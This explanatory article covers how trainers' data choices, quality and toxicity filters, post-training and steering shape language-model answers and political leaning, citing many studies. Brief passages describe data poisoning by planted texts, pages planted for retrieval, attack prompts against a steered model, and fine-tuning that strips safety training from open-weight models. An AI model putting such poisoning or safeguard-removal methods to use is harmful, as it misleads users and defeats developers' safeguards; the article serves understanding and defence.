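# How the choice of training data can bias or manipulate what a language model says

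## What does a model's trainer choose, and how does each choice reach the answers?

A language model is a computer program that calculates how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It writes by picking a continuation, adding it to the text and repeating the process. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar chatbots all produce their answers this way. In a process called training, the program learns how to choose words from examples that people have picked, without anyone writing down the rules.

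The trainer is the company, group or person who decides how a model is trained. A trainer that also releases the model is called the developer. The trainer assembles a corpus, the texts the model learns from, and decides which texts to include, which to give more weight and which to rewrite. This work is called curation. Later, the trainer also decides which of the model's own answers to reward. These decisions can make a model more accurate or polite, but they can also make it favour one side of a dispute, repeat falsehoods, or work badly for people whose language is missing from the corpus.

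### Why a model reproduces the proportions in its corpus

Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then calculates a penalty, called the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is close to zero when that probability is high and grows as the probability falls. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) compares this procedure to hiking through mountains at night without a light, feeling for the steepest way down, taking a small step, and repeating until the ground is flat.

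What lies at the bottom of the valley matters for everything else. Suppose that a phrase about a certain bridge occurs 1,000 times in a corpus, and that the next word is "safe" 700 times and "unsafe" 300 times. If the model gives "safe" the probability q, its average loss is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

This loss is smallest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61. It rises to 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 1.39 at q = 0.99. The model therefore minimises its loss by matching the proportions in the training data. The formula doesn't depend on whether the bridge is safe. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) states the general result that minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from those of the training data.

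Experiments with contradictory corpora mostly agree with the algebra. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied its training data would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule, the correct ones got between 43.5% and 48.8%, a shortfall Krestnikov attributes to the false solutions being slightly shorter. When the errors were random, the correct share reached 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters, though smaller models showed no such preference. Correct solutions therefore had a modest advantage over random errors but usually none over a consistent false rule, although they did have some advantage over one false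 rule of a different construction. These models are far smaller than any commercial chatbot, so the direction of the result is more informative than the percentages.

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) took four larger models that could already write and trained them further on short biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of these people, the training data included two biographies that disagreed on one fact, such as the person's university. When asked about those people, the models spread probability over competing answers in their last layers. Models trained on only one version of each biography still converged on a single answer.

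Gaps in a corpus can also cause errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model trained on a corpus with no mistakes will still make some. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them. The paper concludes that if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a model trained on it should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training.

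### Choices about the corpus

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict tokens across a huge corpus. Most developers don't publish what goes into that corpus, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute made the corpus for the model family of the same name, so the order of decisions is easy to follow.

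A trainer first chooses the sources of the text. Of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, 76.1% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Academic PDFs supply 13.6%, program code 6.9%, and Wikipedia with its sister project Wikibooks 0.04%. Some selection happens by default. The program that gathered the PDFs followed website owners' instructions to crawlers and stopped at paywalls, so the mix includes articles from paywalled journals only if they are free elsewhere. GenLaw, a project on generative AI and the law, points out that testing every such decision by experiment would cost too much, so dataset creators make many of them without much validation.

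Next, filters discard individual documents. Olmo 3's first filters, which target spam, adult content and text in languages other than English, among other things, removed 84.6% of 252.6 billion web documents. The team then removed duplicates, which cut the remaining 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Deduplication also changes the proportions of the data. It reduces a press release that a thousand sites copied word for word to about one copy, but keeps the documents in which a thousand people made the same point in their own words.

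The trainer then decides how much weight to give each text. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes this as assigning each text a whole number, where zero drops the text, one keeps it, and anything higher repeats it. Between the Olmo 3 pool and the final mix, mathematical web pages grew about four and a half times and code tripled, while general web text shrank by almost half. The Olmo 3 team also weighted documents by a quality score. One example curve in their report discards the lowest-scoring 40% and repeats the top 5% seven times.

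To choose the weights, the team trained many tiny models, each on a different blend, scored every one on a set of test tasks, and fitted a formula that predicts scores from the blend. They then searched for the blend with the best predicted score, within limits on repetition. For web text, the best predicted blend strongly favoured science, mathematics and software. When the team used tests that stressed other skills, the blend shifted to suit them. Whoever picks the tests therefore indirectly picks part of the corpus. "Politics" is one of the 24 topics into which the team sorted the web, and its share can change even if nobody on the team considered politics.

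The trainer may also change the text itself by cutting lines from documents, having a model rephrase the documents, or adding synthetic text, meaning text written by a model. Trainers add much of this material late. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as a phase between pretraining and the later stages, with more specialised data such as mathematics, code and examples of instructions. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total. Ettinger and colleagues held back question-and-answer material for these later phases, partly because it tends to have an outsized effect on test results. A text's share of the tokens is therefore a poor guide to its influence if it comes late and resembles users' questions.

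### Choices after pretraining

The result so far is a base model, which continues documents. If somebody types a question, it may well continue with a second question. Post-training turns it into a model that answers questions.

The trainer usually begins by fine-tuning the base model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of example answers written by people or other models. The loss is the same as before, so the model copies the examples' proportions. If the examples always decline to take sides on abortion, the model will mostly decline too. The trainer then rewards outputs. Raters compare two answers and record which is better, producing preference data. Often a second model, the reward model, learns from this data to score new answers. For mathematics or code, a program can check the result. The order of these stages varies. According to *Represented but misread* (2026),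 the open model OLMo 2 was trained on examples, then preferences, then checkable rewards, while another open model, Apertus 1.5, had reinforcement learning (training by reward) before its preference stage and a final alignment stage after it.

Xie and colleagues explain that reward raises the probability of whatever scores well, however rare it was in the training data, and that over repeated updates even a slight advantage can grow into near-certainty. An answer that one writer in fifty would have given can become the model's standard reply.

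Two further choices do not change the model's parameters. The system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that the developer places at the start of each conversation and can rewrite without retraining the model. Retrieval means looking up web pages or documents while answering, and the developer decides which ones the model may read. Telling a model to ignore a bad page does not reliably work. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models two sources, one of them untrustworthy, and told them to ignore the untrustworthy one while writing a summary. None of the models, including several of that year's leading ones, kept it out of their summaries entirely.

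### A mixture of two sources

A small example shows how much weighting alone can do. Take a claim on which two sources differ. Among the passages in source A that address the claim, 90% affirm it. In source B, 20% do. Let w be A's share of all such passages in the corpus. A model that reproduces proportions affirms the claim with probability

P = 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w.

When A and B have equal shares, the model affirms the claim 55% of the time. This rises to 76% at w = 0.8 and to 90% if the trainer drops B. Each 0.1 of weight moved from B to A adds seven percentage points. The trainer can cause this shift without forging or even reading any of the passages.

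The weight w in the formula is A's share of the relevant passages, which can differ greatly from its share of the corpus. Suppose A and B contribute equal numbers of documents, but one in 1,000 of A's documents mentions the claim, compared with one in 100 of B's. Then w is 1/11, and the model affirms the claim about 26% of the time. A trainer who balanced the two sources by size would have tilted the answer far towards B, probably without knowing it.

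### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula treats the model as if it drew a passage at random. In fact a good predictor uses the context to infer what kind of text it is continuing. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write this as

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz,

where u is the next utterance, c the context and z the unseen speaker, with that speaker's beliefs, mood and aims. The weights on the speakers depend on the context. In the two-source case, a prompt that reads 95% like source A yields an affirmation about 87% of the time, and a prompt that reads 95% like source B yields one about 24% of the time. One model gives both answers, and w need not have changed.

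Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, produced the effect on purpose. They trained a model on documents that each began with the web address of their source, then put addresses in front of test questions. On a common-sense test, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with the address of a trivia site. On similar tests, made-up addresses hardly changed the scores of a model trained without addresses, so the size of the effect depends on how clearly the training data marks its sources.

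When sources conflict, models also weigh them by more than how often their claims appear. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that models give more credence to formal text with few spelling errors, apparently because text with these features tends to agree with most of the training data. In *Taken out of context* (2023), fine-tuned models learned which of two invented news sources was more reliable and repeated its version. If source B in the example is well edited and A is a carelessly written forum, B will probably influence the answers more than its share of the data would suggest.

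Post-training makes this arithmetic even less reliable. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), on Anthropic's alignment blog, that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine the answers. They are unsure how complete this account is. Kang and colleagues reach a similar view from their equation, in which the speaker's personality hardly depends on the context after post-training. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) adds that post-training typically trains only the Assistant's side of a conversation, and that outputs lose variety mainly in that role. If the Assistant resembles the writers of source A, it may affirm the claim about 90% of the time whether w was 0.5 or 0.8.

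Training by reward can then push the figure past anything in the corpus. The evidence comes from research on calibration, the match between a model's stated or computed confidence and how often it is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) shows in theory that models trained by next-token prediction should be well calibrated under certain conditions, and finds no reason to expect this after training by reward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that post-training harms calibration even where accuracy improves. In an experiment by Xie and colleagues, further training on example answers cut one model's average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while preference and reward training made its confidence less reliable. So 76% is a reasonable guess for a base model given a neutral prompt, but only a starting point for a finished chatbot,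 whose figure could be close to 0 or 100%.

The corpus still matters. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training works largely by selecting among characters and concepts the model learned in pretraining. If so, a point of view that rarely appears in the corpus would be hard to bring out later.

### Four things that people call bias

People who call a model biased may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

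Slant is a systematic tendency to favour one side of a contested question. A model can be slanted without stating a falsehood, for instance by always putting one party's case first and at greater length. Measuring slant requires a neutral point, and the mixture example doesn't contain one. A weight of 0.5 isn't necessarily neutral, because the resulting 55% depends on which two sources were mixed. If the claim is a settled fact, 55% is a bad score.

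Falsehood is easier to define because the answer only has to be wrong. It need not favour any side. For example, Krestnikov's models had learned an incorrect rule of arithmetic, which gave no side an advantage.

A corpus can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose ten sound trials have tested a painkiller, which beat a placebo in three and did no better in seven. A trainer keeps the reports of the three successes and drops the other seven. Somebody who checks the corpus line by line will find no error, since each report describes its own trial correctly. Yet a model trained on these reports will tell users that the drug works, and it can cite real trials in support. If a user asks how many trials there were, it will probably answer three, which is false. The trainer's selection is at fault because it depended on the trials' results. Leaving texts out is not a fault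 in itself, since every corpus omits nearly everything.

The fourth meaning is worse service to a group. Olmo 3's web filter keeps only documents it classifies as English. A model trained this way will presumably serve Swahili speakers badly, with clumsy grammar and limited knowledge. This can happen even if the model takes no side on any question and nobody intended to exclude those speakers.

### Steering and data poisoning

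Steering is any deliberate act by a developer that shifts what a model tends to say, whereas data poisoning is done by an outsider, who plants texts where a trainer will collect them so that the model learns from them. The training program treats both the same way, because a planted page affects the loss exactly as any other page does. Krestnikov notes that poisoning is usually coordinated and internally consistent, which is the sort of error that training did not filter out in the main experiments.

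A trainer has far more ways to influence a model's answers than an outsider does. An outsider can only add text, which filters and deduplication may remove. The trainer can delete opposing texts, repeat favoured ones, write the example answers, set the rewards and, after training, write the system prompt. The trainer also knows about its own changes, but may not know that an outsider has poisoned the data.

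Some cases fall under neither heading. A spam filter that discards text in a particular dialect shifts the model's answers without anyone intending it. A campaign group that publishes one-sided articles for human readers isn't poisoning the training data, even if a crawler later collects them. A page planted for a chatbot to retrieve affects the chatbot's answer without any training. Responsibility can also pass from one party to the other. A trainer who discovers planted documents and keeps them because he or she likes their effect on the answers has started to steer.

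## Can filtering out bad text make a model more reliable and more biased at once?

Nobody can read the billions of pages a crawler collects, so trainers leave most of the selection to quality filters, programs that score texts and drop those below a threshold before training. Because of what the score measures, the same filter can improve a model's test results and remove some people's writing more often than other people's.

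### What the filters measure

OpenAI used an influential filter of this kind for GPT-3, its 2020 model. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. They trained a classifier to distinguish reference texts, chosen to stand for good writing, from 240 million words of ordinary web pages from Common Crawl. The reference texts were 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The classifier gives a weight to each word and short phrase on a page, adds up the weights and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. It was right on 91.7% of the texts held back for testing. A developer can use such a classifier to score web pages, then either keep only those above a fixed threshold or, as OpenAI did, keep pages at random with better odds for higher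 scores.

If the two sets are equally large, an ideal classifier gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref(x) is the probability of finding such a page among the reference texts and p_web(x) the probability of finding it on the web at large. A score of 0.9 means that pages like this one are nine times as common in the reference texts. Nothing in the formula refers to accuracy or good writing. A true and well-written page gets a low score if it deals with something that Wikipedia and books seldom mention.

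The classifier can also learn accidental features of the reference set. In one experiment in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), the reference texts happened to be shorter than the web pages, and the classifier learned to treat short texts as better. Removing long documents from the reference set did not fix this. The bias disappeared only when the researchers also matched the web pages to the reference texts in length. The paper suggests that such filters still help because they remove the worst text, whether or not what remains closely resembles the reference set.

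A toxicity filter removes a defined category of text and keeps everything else. For years the standard tool has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw trained it on online comments that raters had checked for insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on identity. It scores text from 0 to 1, and the trainer removes text that scores above a chosen threshold. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) applied the tool to C4, a widely used selection from Common Crawl. A threshold of 0.9 removed 5% of the text, and a threshold of 0.3 removed 39%. A cruder method, which drops every page containing any word on a list of obscenities, removed 21%.

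### Whose writing disappears

To find out whom the GPT-3 filter disadvantages, Gururangan's team scored 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers, then compared 968 of the schools using census and school data. Average scores were higher for larger schools and for schools in areas that were more urban, better educated or more expensive to live in. Each effect is modest on its own. One extra point of average score, on a scale of 100, goes with a rise of 14 percentage points in the urban share of the population, a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees, or a doubling of house prices. But these advantages tend to occur together. By the paper's coefficients, a school would score about ten points more if it had four times as many pupils, its county were 70 percentage points more urban, and its neighbourhood had 34 percentage points more graduates and house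 prices four times as high. All the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools, however, and public schools scored slightly higher than private ones.

The students' choice of topic mattered more. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, so filtering by these scores also changes how much politics a corpus contains. Pieces that used "I" or "you" scored five points lower.

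School newspapers are an unusual part of the web, and these schools all used the same website template. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied a broader range of sites. It collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites, extracted each owner's interests, occupation and country where the page gave them, and ran ten filters on another page from the same site. If a filter drops the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages and treats every group alike, each group loses about 10%. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents' pages, while 38% of news correspondents' pages scored in the top tenth. A classifier with Wikipedia as its only reference favoured sopranos and composers instead. Choosing reference texts therefore works much like choosing subjects, which favours some occupations over others.

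Lucy and colleagues expected organisations, which can afford editors, to score higher than individuals, but nearly all the filters scored individuals higher. A country's wealth did not predict how its pages scored. The clearest geographical effect came from programs that check whether a page is in English. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, although a first check had already classed every page in the study as probably English. Some of these pages carried a translation beside the English text, and others were full of local names that the program misclassified as another language. Asian pages still scored lowest on these programs after the team controlled for subject and length.

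The most direct test of dialect bias in filters concerns African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans use. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) ran 16 filters on equal numbers of web documents in this variety and in the mainstream English of white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to drop the texts in African American Language. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference, which makes it harder to blame Wikipedia's formal style for the problem.

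The figure of 13 out of 16 may overstate the effect of dialect itself. The team used another classifier to find the African American texts, and that classifier makes many mistakes. When three native speakers checked documents it had flagged in C4, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half, and in only 23% of those the classifier was surest about. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a filter ought to remove. The African American documents in the filter test were also about a third shorter on average, and several filters give longer texts higher scores.

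The same caution applies to a comparison based on the paper's counts for C4. Filtering with a list of obscenities removed 37% of the documents flagged as African American Language but only about 8% of all documents. Some of the difference must come from rap lyrics. Filters are only part of the reason the dialect is scarce in training data, because it was scarce before filtering. Even in the corpus where it was most common, flagged documents made up 0.18% of the total.

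These three studies show that the filters cut text unevenly, but none of them trained a model on the text that remained. It is therefore only an inference, though a reasonable one given how training works, that the resulting models serve home inspectors or speakers of African American Language worse.

### What filtering does to a model

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters. These models are small by today's standards, but the experiment is still instructive because the team measured several abilities at once. The table shows the results for C4 as percentage changes from a model trained on the unfiltered text.

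| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxic text | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, light | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Toxicity, medium | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Toxicity, strict | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Reversed (drops the least toxic text) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Quality, light | 91% | +7.3 | −0.1 | +2.5 |
| Quality, medium | 73% | +11.1 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
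| Quality, strict | 46% | +9.6 | +1.8 | +0.7 |

The strict toxicity filter halved the model's toxic output but also made the model worse at recognising toxic text. Its recognition score fell by 5.2% on average, and by more on difficult material. On a set of hateful and harmless posts that people had written to fool classifiers, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The team had fine-tuned every model on labelled examples before this test, so later training did not make up for what pretraining had left out. This loss matters to a company that wants to use a model for content moderation.

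Quality filtering had nearly the opposite effect. It made the models better at answering questions and, except at the lightest setting, at recognizing toxic text, but it also made them produce more of it. Books may partly explain this, since they score high for quality because their sentences are well edited, but also contain a lot of sex and swearing. When the team left books out of a different corpus, toxic output fell by 6.2% and recognition of toxic text by 1.3%. But books can't be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality text from C4 also raised toxic output, by 9.7%.

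The effect of filtering on question answering evidently depends on which text is removed as well as how much. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the toxicity filters may have hurt question answering merely by leaving less text to learn from. But the strict quality filter removed more text than the strict toxicity filter did, and the model trained on the remainder still answered slightly better than one trained on unfiltered text.

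### One tool for filtering and grading

The column for toxic output has a further problem, because the same tool, Perspective API, did both the toxicity filtering and these measurements. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examines 241 papers that use or study the tool, of which 29 used it to filter training text and 61 to evaluate language models. According to the research it reviews, the tool too often scores African American English, reclaimed slurs and writing about gay and transgender people as toxic, and it misses implied hatred.

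Suppose that the same tool filters the training data and grades the model's output, and that it flags 90% of open insults but only 10% of veiled ones. If a corpus contains 1,000 of each, 100 open and 900 veiled insults remain after filtering. A model that reproduces these proportions will be insulting about half as often as before. But for every 1,000 insults the tool would have flagged in the model's output without filtering, it will now flag 180, a fall of 82%. Harmless text that the tool wrongly flags also exaggerates the improvement, because filtering removes that text from the corpus and its absence from the model's output then counts as progress.

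Hartmann's paper argues that this loop exists but doesn't measure its size, so nobody knows how much of the 52% reduction it accounts for. Jigsaw has also retrained the tool over time without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, 49% fewer were rated toxic. Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026, after which no one will be able to repeat the old measurements. The evidence for the loss in recognition is stronger, because those tests came with their own labels.

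### The case for keeping bad text

A model that needs to see abuse in training to recognise it may also need to see it to avoid producing it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by training copies of a one-billion-parameter model on the same 20 billion tokens of C4, plus varying amounts of posts from the message board 4chan, from none to a quarter of the mix.

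Their reasoning starts from how a model stores concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. The team's toy experiment used twelve directions in four dimensions, which can't all be at right angles, and at least one pair must have a cosine of 0.43 or more. The experiment showed that a concept overlaps less with others as examples of it become more frequent. If the direction for toxicity overlaps little with others, a trainer can push the model away from toxicity without disturbing much else.

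That is roughly what happened. Before any detoxification, the model trained on 10% 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, scoring 49.5 out of 100 against 41.4. The team then lightly steered both models as they generated text, shifting their activations away from the toxic direction. The 4chan model's score fell to 16.3, while the clean model's fell only to 36.3. With training on preference data, the 4chan model scored 27.5 and the clean model 38.9. With fine-tuning on example answers, the scores were close, at 37.6 and 39.3. The 4chan model's advantage under steering was greatest when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and it shrank at higher proportions.

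The method has drawbacks. Strong steering cut the 4chan model's toxicity to 2.6, as scored again by Perspective API, but raised its loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23, a serious decline in how well it predicts such text. The team also reports that training on 4chan data made a steered model harder to attack with prompts designed to force harmful answers. Of 200 attacks, 77 succeeded with the 4chan data and 92 without it, a difference that could be chance. A user who obtains the model's parameters can also turn the steering off, which leaves a model more toxic than the clean one.

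Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, go further and ask whether a trainer with enough computing power should filter at all. They compared a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. For each of the six datasets, they looked for the lowest loss that any combination of model size and training time could reach. Most of the filters clearly helped a model of 15 million parameters. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the raw sample than on any filtered version if they were trained for long enough.

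Even adding documents with their words in random order improved the 330-million-parameter model, except when the largest amount was added, presumably because "France" and "Paris" still appeared together. The benefit disappeared for the first word of a document, where the model has no context to tell scrambled text from normal text. Given some context, a large model can apparently learn from junk text and keep it separate from everything else, but a small model lacks the capacity.

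Mohri and colleagues estimate that filtering the whole of Common Crawl would stop helping once training used about 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far, and they extrapolated from samples at least 24,000 times smaller than the full crawl. For now, their result does little to weaken the practical case for filtering. They also measured only how well a model predicts fairly clean text and answers standard test questions. They didn't measure toxicity, and a model that has learned to predict everything on the web can also produce the toxic text found there.

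### Withholding dangerous knowledge

A developer may want to leave some text out no matter how much computing power it has. The parameters of open-weight models are public, so anyone can retrain such a model to undo its safety training, often within a few hundred steps. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of a model from the start.

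Their filter has two stages. The first passes any document with fewer than two words from a list of technical terms, which takes little compute and clears over 90% of the corpus. A classifier then checks whether the remaining documents are really about the dangerous subjects. The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, and then attacked them by fine-tuning on texts about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this attack for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. The team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

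This seems to conflict with the 4chan experiment, where leaving bad text out made a model harder to correct. The likely explanation is that a model can't guess the particular facts that make up a laboratory technique, but it can put together a rude manner from ordinary words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction, saying that filtering seems to work better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

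Removing dangerous information from training data is a limited safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use such information if someone puts it in the prompt or the model finds it with a search tool. None of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both supplied the information and fine-tuned the model.

Filters of this kind also discard harmless text. In the late phase of training, the word list alone would have removed 9.4% of documents, but the classifier let nearly half of those through. The stricter version of the filter skips the classifier and removes them all. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) addresses this problem by filtering single tokens, since otherwise useful documents often contain unwanted passages. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead tries to confine the unwanted knowledge to one part of a model, so that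 the trainer can remove it afterwards. Its tests used models of at most 254 million parameters, with Spanish and Wikipedia's biology articles as substitutes for dangerous knowledge.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced ability in the withheld field more in larger models. That is compatible with Mohri's finding, because a bigger model may get more out of whatever text it has, so it benefits more from junk and loses more when a whole subject is missing.

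### Reliable in which sense?

People who call a model reliable often mean that what it says is true, but quality filters do little to select for truth. Gururangan and colleagues scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as accurate and 7,700 from outlets they rate as inaccurate. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, so a false story in competent newspaper prose passes the filter. Mohri and colleagues offer some reassurance. They searched Common Crawl for documents bearing on test questions in four subjects and had a language model sort them. In astronomy, before any filtering, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. On questions where a falsehood is more popular than the truth, a filter that compares a document's style with Wikipedia's probably won't help.

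A quality filter improves accuracy on tests, at least at the budgets trainers have now, but it removes text about unfashionable subjects and trades and probably text in some dialects. In Longpre's experiments it also made a model more likely to produce abuse. A toxicity filter makes a base model safer for public use but worse at judging other people's posts, and it may make post-training less effective. A filter for dangerous knowledge makes a safeguard harder to remove, but presumably makes the model less useful to honest virologists.

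The right filter therefore depends on what the model is for. Longpre and colleagues advise trainers who want a model that detects abuse well to reverse the toxicity filter and remove the least toxic text, which would be a very poor choice for a children's tutor. A trainer who builds one model for both purposes has to either accept worse performance at one of them or keep the toxic text and rely on later training to control its effects.

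## Do models take on the political leaning of the texts chosen for them?

A quality filter can change how much political text a corpus contains. Researchers have also studied which side those texts take and whether a model trained on them takes the same side. Some have compared existing corpora with existing models, while others have retrained one model on politically opposed sources. Only retraining can show that the texts cause a model's leaning, but experiments so far have reproduced just a small part of what developers do when they train a model.

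### What the corpora contain

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, counted the political texts in several open corpora. They posted the paper in September 2025 and later revised it to cover newer models. They chose Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three model families whose training data do not overlap. They drew documents at random from each corpus, aiming for 500,000 from Dolma 3, Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus, and 200,000 from most of the others. They excluded code and mathematics collections and non-English documents.

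Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Their instructions were to consider partisan vocabulary (such as "death tax" versus "estate tax"), agreement with the positions of the American parties, and what the text emphasised or left out. If one model labelled a document as leaning and the other labelled it neutral, the document counted as leaning.

| Texts | Used for | Left | Right | Left per right | Correlation with the model's stances |
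|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preference data | Olmo 3, preference stage | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

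Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.66 to 6.28. On average, 5.4% of the documents in the pretraining and midtraining corpora took a political side, compared with 2.46% in the post-training data. However, the political documents in the post-training data were more one-sided.

The classifier behind these counts found 75% of the right-leaning articles in a test set of news labelled by people, but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. If it made the same errors on Dolma 3, the true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning texts there would be about 2.25 instead of 1.77, ignoring false alarms. The classifier may miss more left-leaning articles because the two labelling models lean left and label mildly left-leaning prose as neutral.

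False alarms are harder to correct for. The classifier labeled 14% of the neutral news articles as left- or right-leaning. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary web pages must be lower, since it flagged only 6% of Dolma 3 in total, but even a 2% rate would mean that about a third of the flagged documents were neutral.

As a check, the team matched web addresses to the 94 most-visited American news outlets. Depending on the corpus, 80% to 86% of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets. But the team had classed 74 of the 94 outlets, or 79%, as left-leaning, so the share would be about the same if every outlet supplied the same number of documents. Most of this imbalance therefore existed before any trainer selected documents. The team calls the check classifier-free, but according to the paper's appendix, they restricted it to documents the classifier had marked as left or right, so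 it may not be fully independent.

Left- and right-leaning documents differed in topic, with the left-leaning ones more often about minority rights, renewable energy and housing, and the right-leaning ones about taxation, Christianity and gun laws. Equal numbers of each are therefore not the natural target, and Ceron and colleagues do not argue for them. They want developers to document what a corpus contains, so that others can trace a model's behaviour back to it.

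### Do the models' answers match?

To measure the models' stances, the team used 239 statements from online questionnaires that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One statement was that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. The team gave each model every statement in 72 wordings, 30 times per wording, and averaged the answers into a score between −1 and 1 for each of eight policy issues.

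Another language model judged whether the sampled documents supported or opposed the same eight policies. With S supporting and O opposing documents, a corpus's score is

(S − O) / (S + O).

In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, for a score of 0.59 (supporting minus opposing documents, divided by their total). On law and order, 705 supported tougher policies and 919 opposed them, for a score of −0.13.

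The team then correlated the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means they rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means no linear relation. The average over seven pairings of model and data was 0.88. The table omits the seventh, which pairs the finished Olmo 3 chatbot with the preference data and also gives 0.93. Pythia's correlation is not statistically significant, since its 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.93. Pythia often failed to give a usable answer.

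The average correlation of 0.88 is much weaker evidence than it seems that models absorb the politics of their data. Each correlation is based on only eight data points, and five of the seven pairings involve Olmo 3. Correlation also doesn't measure how strongly a corpus or model leans, so a corpus that leans slightly left on some issues can correlate perfectly with a model that leans heavily left on the same ones.

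A high correlation is also easy to reach with only eight data points that fall into two groups. In RefinedWeb, most documents with a stance favour social welfare, international cooperation, environmental protection and minority rights, and most oppose free-market economics, spending cuts, limits on migration and tougher policing. By the paper's counts, a model that answered the first four with a flat yes and the other four with a flat no would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, slightly higher than the 0.88 of Falcon2, which was trained on it.

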